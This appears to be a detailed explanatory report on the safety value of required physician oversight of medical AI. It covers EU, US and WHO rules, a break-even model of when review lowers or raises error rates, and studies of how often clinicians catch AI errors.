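# The safety value of required physician oversight of medical AI

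## What physician oversight of medical AI is and which rules require it

Physician oversight of medical AI means keeping a doctor in a position to check, change or stop what an AI system produces for a patient. These systems range from software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram to large language models (LLMs), which now draft letters, suggest diagnoses and prepare orders. Laws, regulators and professional bodies in many countries call for a doctor's involvement, usually citing safety. There is less agreement on what the doctor should do. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, describes "human-in-the-loop", the usual term for this arrangement, as "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

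"Physician oversight" can mean many different things, as an ordinary prescription renewal shows. Suppose a woman of 58 has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for six years, and her pharmacy asks her clinic for another 90 days' supply. An AI system reads the request and her record. It finds a good blood-pressure reading from the spring and a blood test from fourteen months ago with normal kidney function and potassium, and proposes a renewal at the same dose. But two weeks earlier a cardiologist at another hospital started her on spironolactone, and the cardiologist's letter is in her file as a scanned page that the system did not read. Both drugs raise potassium, and very high potassium can stop the heart, so she needs a blood test before anyone renews the lisinopril.

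Under routine review, a physician checks every AI output before it takes effect. In this case, she can catch the mistake if she opens the scanned letter. If she reads only the software's summary, she has the same information the software used and will probably agree with its output.

The clinic could instead let the system renew the straightforward cases and pass the rest to a doctor. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this in which the AI acts alone on cases that meet set criteria and supports clinicians on the others. Much then depends on the criteria. A rule that sends every patient without a blood test in the past twelve months to a physician would stop this renewal, even though the software missed the letter, but an eighteen-month cutoff would let it through.

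A physician can also review one in twenty renewals after they go out. This does nothing for patients outside the sample, but it gives the clinic an error rate to act on. In the least direct form of oversight, a physician opens no individual files and monitors totals, such as hospital admissions for high potassium among patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed. A rise would point to a fault, but only months later, after some patients had been harmed.

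The flagged-case arrangement and the one-in-twenty check are both sampled review, in which physicians look at a selected share of outputs before or after those outputs take effect. If a renewal reaches the pharmacy without a physician approving that particular case, the system is operating autonomously, even if the renewal is checked later. AMIA similarly distinguishes a clinical loop, in which someone at the point of care accepts, modifies or overrides an output, from a governance loop, which deals with approving the system itself. The physician who watches admission totals works in the governance loop.

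### How much the system may do by itself

The physician's role depends partly on what the software is allowed to do. Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposes a five-level scale for AI that supports clinical decisions. The lisinopril renewal can illustrate each level.

| Level | Name | The renewal at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the last blood test, the current dose and the drug's warnings. |
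| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a renewal at the same dose, and the physician writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the finished order, which goes out only when a physician confirms it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends renewals itself, for listed drugs and within fixed limits. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's blood pressure over months, ordering tests and changing doses as results arrive. |

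The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to run, and Liu requires explicit, informed authorization of each case before release. A physician who confirms forty renewals in a batch has explicitly authorized each one, but her authorization is probably not informed. At A3, case-by-case authorization is no longer required. Utah has allowed a pilot of prescription renewals without it.

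The scale classifies a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several levels at once. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a 2026 text for leaders of academic medical centres, describes inbox tools that draft clinicians' replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. A single setting moves such a tool from A2 to A3. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) recommends an "AI Resident" that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review, which keeps it at about A2.

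Liu's scale is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that two hospitals would classify the same tool the same way. Liu lists agreement between classifiers among the things that independent evaluators still have to test. Liu also holds that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task, so a higher level does not mean a better system.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks into four tiers by what could go wrong. Tier 0 holds the tasks that a physician must lead because the stakes are high or the output is hard to verify, while tier 1 includes summaries and draft documentation. Severe or irreversible harm, time pressure, uncertainty and concerns about equity are all reasons for closer review. Time pressure is an awkward criterion, because physicians who must decide quickly are also the least able to review the output. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* puts more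 weight on timing, and recommends oversight before an irreversible action rather than a nominal sign-off at the end.

At A4, even a careful check of every step may not be enough. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* describes how actions that are each defensible can together leave fewer options for correcting course. For example, a dose increase in March, a second drug in May and a postponed blood test in June may each be reasonable, so a physician who approved them one at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

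### Images, risk scores and text

The case for review also depends on the kind of system. Of all medical AI, image readers give the reviewing physician the most evidence to check, because they answer a narrow question about a picture the physician can see too. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ analysis, describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag may mean a needless biopsy, and overriding it means paperwork and exposure to a lawsuit. But the physician can see the nodule in dispute, and a tissue sample or time will show which judgment was right.

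With risk scores, by contrast, a physician cannot tell whether the number is right by examining one patient. Suppose software in an emergency department puts a patient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 12 percent. That score is consistent with the patient having sepsis or not having it. It is accurate if about 12 in 100 patients who receive it turn out to have the condition. A physician can notice a mistyped temperature or know something that the score leaves out, but finding other errors requires comparing scores with outcomes across many patients, so approving each score adds little. Toro-Tobon notes that hospitals often develop such scores locally and that the scores often escape regulation, so there may be no regulator making that comparison either.

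An LLM's output can contain an error in any sentence or leave out something important. A physician who checks a summary for a missing allergy has to go back to the record, which uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save. Because an LLM will respond to almost any request, clinicians will also ask it questions on which nobody has tested it. The need for review is therefore large, but Toro-Tobon observes that the generative AI family doctors use is often a general-purpose product outside medical device rules.

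LLMs also increasingly act as agents, using other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Automation* that this brings the AI's output causally closer to what happens to the patient. For example, an agent can send a wrong order directly to the pharmacy, whereas someone has to read a draft before an error in it can affect the patient.

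### What European law requires

Toro-Tobon writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This is a fair summary of the general attitude, but it overstates the content of the legal texts, most clearly the European one.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and halt the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output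 without enough scrutiny. These requirements concern what overseers are able to do and do not oblige a physician to approve each output.

The same article does contain such an obligation for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The article has no equivalent clause for medical AI, where oversight measures must instead be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. That standard could allow sampled review and even autonomous operation that someone monitors.

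Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use the systems, including hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk to health, and report serious incidents. It must also follow the manufacturer's instructions for use, which can make routine review compulsory and give the manufacturer considerable influence over how much review the law requires. For example, if the instructions for an image reader require a radiologist to confirm every finding, a hospital that skips the confirmation violates Article 26.

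Neither article binds medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which includes medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Guidance from before the change can give an outdated deadline. For example, *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), gives August 2026. The guide also cites an EU study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

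Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, they will cover the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, because the Act treats an AI device as high-risk whenever device law requires an outside body to assess it. The industry had lobbied for device law alone to set the AI requirements, but the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it did not get this. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would partly do so by making device law the main framework for medical AI.

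The oversight duties may apply to emergency triage tools sooner. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, another law firm's commentary, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines a triage tool can be high-risk both as a device and as an Annex III use, with the two classifications applying in parallel. On that reading, the duties would apply to such a tool in December 2027, eight months before they apply to an image reader.

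The Omnibus applies the high-risk rules to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose makers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An image reader that a private clinic buys in 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run for years without Article 14 applying to it.

There is also no agreed test yet of what "effectively overseen" means. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines. They have since published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards that would explain how manufacturers can meet the remaining requirements are still in development.

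### The FDA, the states and the WHO

In American federal law, by contrast, the physician's ability to review software's recommendations helps determine whether the software is regulated as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so the FDA does not examine it before sale. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance on decision-support software, which it relaxed in January 2026. Among other changes, it now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

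The condition requires only that the physician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. No one checks whether they do, and the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise. Yet meeting this condition can exempt the software from FDA scrutiny. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarizes them, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The possibility of physician review can therefore replace a regulator's assessment in the United States, but is added to one in the EU.

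A system that sent out lisinopril renewals by itself could not use the American exemption, since no professional would receive a recommendation. Software that reads medical images cannot use it either. When software counts as a device, whether a physician must review each case depends on the use the FDA authorized. Manufacturers of image-reading software commonly get it authorized as an aid to the physician's own reading, but in 2018 the FDA authorized a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

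Some states go further and require a human check of each case. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it. An Illinois law enacted in August 2025 forbids psychotherapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions independently. It allows AI-generated treatment plans only if a licensed professional has reviewed and approved them.

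Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must add a notice saying so, with instructions for reaching a human. The clinic may omit the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Review is therefore optional, but clinics have a reason to claim it because a message looks better without the notice. The statute sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read.

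The WHO's guidance is not binding, but governments and hospitals draw on it. In its 2021 report *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, the WHO says humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It suggests flexible ways to do this, including varying the amount of human discretion, ensuring that a clinician can override the system, and adding points of human supervision along the way. The guidance is closer to Article 14 than to the Texas statute because it calls for human control without specifying whether that requires reviewing every case.

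None of these rules includes a method for adjusting the amount of review to a system's capabilities. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly argues that governance frameworks in general do not define how oversight should scale with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful.

### The safety argument, and the terms for testing it

Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The physician's role is therefore to address risks that testing, good data and careful design have failed to remove.

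Physician oversight can plausibly make medical AI safer. A physician may know something that the software doesn't, as when a patient renewing her lisinopril prescription mentions her new heart pills. Physicians and software may also make mistakes on different patients, and if so, each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A new system can also fail in ways its makers did not foresee, so it is worth having someone with the authority to stop it, even if she rarely uses that authority.

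Each of these points is a claim about what happens in practice, and it can be false. Toro-Tobon calls the underlying assumption fragile because clinicians who already work at the limits of their time and attention would also have to detect the errors of complex systems. Tambone and colleagues similarly argue, on philosophical grounds, that oversight requires competence and independent judgment, which a human's formal presence does not guarantee. Neither work is an experiment, but both give reasons to measure the effect of review before relying on it. Measuring it requires a few defined terms.

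An error is an AI output that a clinician should not act on, according to a standard the evaluators chose beforehand, such as a biopsy result or the joint verdict of specialists who read the whole record. Omissions also count as errors. The proposed lisinopril renewal is an error even if the woman's potassium stays normal.

Severe harm means death, a life-threatening event, lasting disability, or a hospital admission that correct care would have avoided. Most errors do not cause severe harm, and two systems with the same error rate can cause very different amounts of it. For example, a system that makes occasional mistakes with blood thinners will eventually kill someone, while one that renews a harmless skin cream too early just as often is only a nuisance.

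A process measure records what was done, such as whether the correct diagnosis is on file or what share of lisinopril renewals followed a recent blood test. An outcome measure records what happened to the patient, such as an admission for high potassium, a missed cancer or a death. Most studies of medical AI report process measures because researchers can collect them quickly and in large numbers. Severe outcomes are rarer and slower to appear, and a trial may need thousands of patients to detect a difference. But oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, and a better process measure supports that purpose only as far as it predicts what happens to patients.

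## When a second check lowers the error rate and when it raises it

A physician who reviews an AI system's outputs corrects some of its errors, but she also changes some correct outputs into wrong ones. Whether routine review makes the outputs more accurate depends on three quantities. The AI error rate, *a*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that she changes into wrong ones.

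The errors that remain after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

error rate after review = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Review helps if this is smaller than *a*, which happens when the errors she removes, *ac*, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − *a*)*f*. Solving for *a* gives the condition:

*a* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the AI's error rate is below it, review adds more errors than it removes.

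Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 prescription renewals by an AI, corrects half of its errors and spoils 3 percent of its correct outputs, perhaps by cutting a dose that was right. With these hypothetical figures, review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7 percent. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, she corrects 50 of its 100 errors and spoils 27 of its 900 correct renewals, so review lowers the total from 100 errors to 77. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, she corrects 10 of its 20 errors and spoils 29 of its 980 correct renewals, so review raises the total from 20 errors to 39.

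The physician is equally good in both cases, but with the better system she has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change. Even if the AI never made a mistake, 3 percent of the renewals would be wrong after her review.

The common belief that a second check can only help rests on the assumption that *f* is zero. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a mathematical paper on paying people to check AI work, uses a model with this assumption, in which the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the human misses the error. The assumption is reasonable when the reviewer can confirm a correction before she makes it, as when she finds an allergy in the record that the AI missed. It is less reasonable for a judgment such as whether a thyroid nodule looks like cancer, where she replaces one fallible opinion with another.

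### Skill and suspicion

A reviewer can raise her catch rate by becoming more suspicious, but she will then spoil more correct outputs too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes this trade-off with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to raise an alarm. The ability is

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*c*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

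where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the physician above, *d′* is about 1.88. The table compares her with two reviewers who have the same ability but different thresholds for making a change.

| The reviewer changes | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even error rate | Errors after review, AI wrong 10% of the time | Errors after review, AI wrong 2% of the time |
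|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what looks clearly wrong | 24% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| What looks probably wrong | 50% | 3% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Anything doubtful | 73% | 10% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 10.3% |

The most suspicious reviewer catches the most errors, but her cases also have the most errors remaining after review. A hospital that judged its physicians only by the errors they caught would still rank her first.

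Reviewers should therefore override less readily as the AI improves. At an AI error rate of 2 percent, the best threshold for a reviewer of this ability is so strict that she catches only about 13 percent of errors and spoils about 0.13 percent of correct outputs. She then prevents a net of slightly more than one error per 1,000 reviews. Review can still help at low error rates, but only very little, and only if the reviewer has adjusted her threshold correctly.

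*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in a more general model. A person who combined her own information with the AI's perfectly would never make worse decisions for having both. But real people may count the same evidence twice. For example, a physician who has seen a normal potassium result may treat the AI's recommendation as further reassurance, although the AI relied on the same result. In the model, if people keep making this mistake while AI improves, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person it assists. The theorem assumes a particular kind of reviewer, and physicians who learned to use the AI better could postpone the point at which it outperforms them.

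### Severity, time and delay

So far every error has counted equally, although some do far more harm than others. Let *s* be the average harm of an error the reviewer catches, divided by the average harm of one she introduces. The break-even error rate is then *f*/(*sc* + *f*).

If a caught error is five times as harmful as an introduced one, the illustrative physician's break-even AI error rate falls from 5.7 to about 1.2 percent. At an AI error rate of 2 percent, her review still raises the number of errors per 1,000 cases from 20 to 39. But the 10 errors she catches would have done as much harm as 50 of the ones she introduces, and she introduces only 29. Review can therefore be worthwhile at low AI error rates when the errors it catches are much more harmful than the ones it introduces.

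This depends on which errors she catches as well as on how dangerous the AI's errors are. Suppose she mostly fixes small slips in the wording of instructions but sometimes stops a drug that the patient needs. If the errors she catches are on average a fifth as harmful as the ones she makes, break-even rises to about 23 percent.

Review also takes physician time and makes patients wait. Some delays are harmless, but a patient can run out of tablets over a weekend, and a sepsis alert is less useful the later it is approved. If the physician time and delay together amount to *k* per case, measured in the same units of harm, break-even is (*f* + *k*)/(*sc* + *f*). For example, if the time and delay from reviewing 100 renewals do as much harm as one introduced error, the break-even of 1.2 percent rises to about 1.6 percent.

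*Counting the Bandages* calculates when checking AI output saves time in office work. In one example, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error that is present and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking then takes more time than it saves when the AI's error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. Harm to patients is hard to measure in minutes, so the figure itself does not carry over to medicine.

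The same model suggests that the catch rate will fall as AI improves. A checker who knows the true error rate and minimizes total cost spends about 12 minutes on each draft when 10 percent of drafts are wrong, but only about 4 minutes when 2 percent are. Her catch rate drops from about 92 to 58 percent as a result. Checkers may also become less attentive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of motivating a checker grows without limit as AI improves.

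A hospital therefore cannot assume that the catch rate it measured for physicians reviewing a mediocre system will hold for a better one. If the physician in the example caught only 25 percent of errors and still spoiled 3 percent of correct outputs, her break-even error rate would rise to 10.7 percent.

### Errors that the physician and the AI share

Even an attentive physician will struggle to catch the AI's error in a case that she would have gotten wrong on her own. The more of the AI's errors are shared in this way, the smaller the fraction of them a hospital can expect its physicians to catch.

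Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a paired-error audit to measure this before a hospital adopts an LLM. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both answers against a standard chosen beforehand. The paper illustrates the result with 1,000 invented cases:

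| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases, the product of the two rates, but both are wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many. Of the 75 cases in 1,000 that the model gets wrong, clinicians working alone would have got 60 right. The practical ceiling on the share of the model's errors they catch is therefore 80 percent, though they could exceed it because a strange answer from the model may prompt them to look again.

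Reaching that ceiling without changing any correct answers to wrong ones would cut the error rate to 1.5 percent. But the clinician does not know which of the 140 disagreements are the model's mistakes. If she always keeps her own answer, she corrects all 60 errors that only the model made but introduces 80 of her own, and the error rate is 9.5 percent, worse than the model alone. Always accepting the model's answer would be right in 80 of the 140 disagreements, so she improves on the model only if she chooses correctly in more than 80 of them, or 57 percent.

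*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, four of them medical. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34 percent of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 80 percent of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Assuming that people who initially agreed with the AI did not change their minds, these figures imply that they corrected about 45 percent of its errors and overrode about 18 percent of its correct answers. At those rates, a human check lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong more than about 29 percent of the time. This AI was wrong 23 percent of the time, so the check would have raised the error rate. The datasets also cover tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, so this is a rough example of the calculation and not an estimate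 for physicians.

### Why separate checkers fail on the same cases

Software engineers encountered the problem of shared errors decades ago. They hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and using the majority result. This approach assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written by students at two universities. In one million tests, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if failures were independent.

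The programmers had not copied each other. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, and several programmers misunderstood the same points of geometry and computer arithmetic. Critics blamed the students' development methods, but *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that a NASA group reached the same conclusion with programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured.

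Redundancy can still help when errors are shared. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected, yet combining the versions in voting groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting mostly removed the failures of unusually bad versions. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

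Physicians and LLMs tend to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to expect a physician to be a useful check. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 physician diagnoses with the answers of five LLMs on 2,133 written cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. Combining one physician's answer with one model's also produced better results than either alone, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician.

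Models and physicians still missed many of the same diagnoses. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, a single physician had listed it in only 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model. For the model that missed the fewest diagnoses, these percentages imply that it and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24 percent of cases, compared with about 17 percent if their misses were independent. Groups of five physicians listed 55 to 65 percent of the diagnoses that a model had missed.

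These results come from models from 2023 and 2024 and from cases that editors may have chosen for their teaching value. The physicians answered independently, whereas a physician reviewing an AI's answer sees that answer first. The study therefore supports combining separate opinions more directly than asking a physician to approve an AI's opinion.

In mammography, the tendency for AI and radiologists to find the same cases hard looks weaker. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had missed at screening. The models detected 83 and 80 percent of these cancers, compared with 90 and 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found. They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if the radiologists had also missed it.

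Replacing the physician with a second LLM could increase the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than their separate accuracy scores suggest.

Physicians and models can also lose their independence once they see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of 58 sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3 percent when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians commit to a judgment before seeing the model's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements.

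### What a hospital has to measure

A hospital needs to know the AI's error rate before review and the reviewers' catch and false override rates to tell whether review lowers or raises the error rate. The override count that software typically logs is not enough. Suppose physicians change 40 of 1,000 renewals at each of two clinics. At the first, 35 changes correct an error and 5 introduce one. At the second, 10 correct an error and 30 introduce one. Both clinics log 40 overrides, but review removes a net 30 errors at the first and adds a net 20 at the second.

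To find out whether review lowers or raises the error rate, specialists need to judge a random sample of cases, including those the reviewing physician approved unchanged. They assess the AI's original output and the final version by the same standard. They also need to grade the harm that each caught, missed or introduced error could cause, and the hospital needs to record how long review takes and how much it delays patient care. This is slow when errors are rare, because 1,000 outputs from a system with a 2 percent error rate contain only about 20 errors from which to estimate the share that physicians catch.

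Planting known errors among real outputs is quicker. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements too, so the test also detects unnecessary changes. But planting errors makes them more common than in ordinary work, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them.

A paired-error audit helps explain a poor catch rate. If physicians catch 40 percent of the AI's errors but would have got 80 percent of those cases right on their own, a better workflow or more time might help. If they would have got only 45 percent right, more vigilance will achieve little, and the hospital needs a reviewer with different expertise or information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) emphasizes that overseers need the relevant clues in time to use them. For the patient on lisinopril and spironolactone, that means showing the reviewer the cardiologist's scanned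 letter.

The hospital also needs these figures for each type of case, because review can reduce errors in some types even when it adds errors overall. Suppose 150 of 1,000 renewals are for patients with recent prescriptions from another hospital, and the AI makes 30 errors among them but only 10 among the other 850. Its overall error rate is 4 percent, below the illustrative physician's break-even of 5.7 percent. If she reviews every renewal, there will be about 49 errors, compared with 40 if she reviews none and about 29 if she reviews only the 150.

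## How well physicians catch AI errors in practice

In the calculations above, the physician caught half of the AI's errors, but that figure was invented. To estimate how often real physicians catch errors, researchers have mostly given them incorrect AI advice and recorded how often they follow it.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial later published in *NEJM AI* (2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half of the physicians were given the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

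Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 and 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss could have been larger if everyone had.

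The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may reflect help from good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make physicians reliable at catching errors.

An older trial, by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), did compare biased AI with no AI. In it, 457 clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. A systematically biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026). Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. These should have helped them notice when the model was relying on something irrelevant, but they gave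 no significant protection. The trial used a kind of model that predates today's LLMs, so it is better evidence about clinicians than about current AI.

### From following advice to catching errors

Neither trial reports a catch rate directly. A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), comes closer. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a rating for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

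When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists still gave the correct rating 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent. When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. If we treat these figures as rates of catching errors and of wrongly overriding correct suggestions, even the very experienced radiologists would make fewer errors than the AI alone only if it was wrong in more than about 28 percent of cases. This calculation is harsh, because two competent radiologists can differ by one step on the rating scale. The review also warns against applying the figures to practice, since the AI was simulated.

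Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used real LLM errors instead of planted ones. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different forms. The table gives ranges because the radiologists responded somewhat differently depending on whether the LLM's explanation was right.

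| Form of the advice | LLM's first diagnosis was wrong | Wrong diagnoses the radiologists rejected | Right diagnoses the radiologists rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 35% | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 70% | 6–9% |

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw an LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and they rejected 70 percent of the LLM's wrong diagnoses. To correct an error, however, a radiologist must also find the right diagnosis. The LLM alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the group that saw step-by-step reasoning can have replaced at most about 37 percent of the LLM's wrong diagnoses with correct ones. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis may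 still be useful in practice, because a doubtful radiologist can order another test or ask a colleague, which the experiment did not allow.

Evidence from ordinary care is similarly mixed. *Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. They rejected the label in the other three-quarters, perhaps because a clinician can read the tracing in under a minute. By contrast, Sebin and Sebin report that in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of the 115 appeared in the final documentation. Clinicians therefore kept at most 42 percent out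 of the documentation, though they might have written some of the 67 without the LLM.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in ordinary care, found no sign that physicians copied an LLM's work. Some physicians received the output of a chatbot called PreA before seeing a patient. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence on whether physicians catch errors, because the result could be the same whether they checked the output carefully or barely read it.

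### Why physicians miss errors

LLMs write fluently and usually sound confident, whether or not they are right. Many writers attribute automation bias to this, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested the idea directly. Fluency cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the mammogram study deferred to a category with no accompanying prose.

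The radiology experiment offers an indirect test. If physicians used the LLM's reasoning to check its diagnosis, a faulty explanation should have made them more suspicious. Yet radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted a correct diagnosis 94 percent of the time when the explanation was wrong and 91 percent of the time when it was right. They seem to have judged the diagnosis by how well it fitted the case and paid little attention to the reasoning. This did no harm in these cases because the diagnosis was correct, but a physician who ignores faulty reasoning is also less likely to notice when it has led to a wrong answer.

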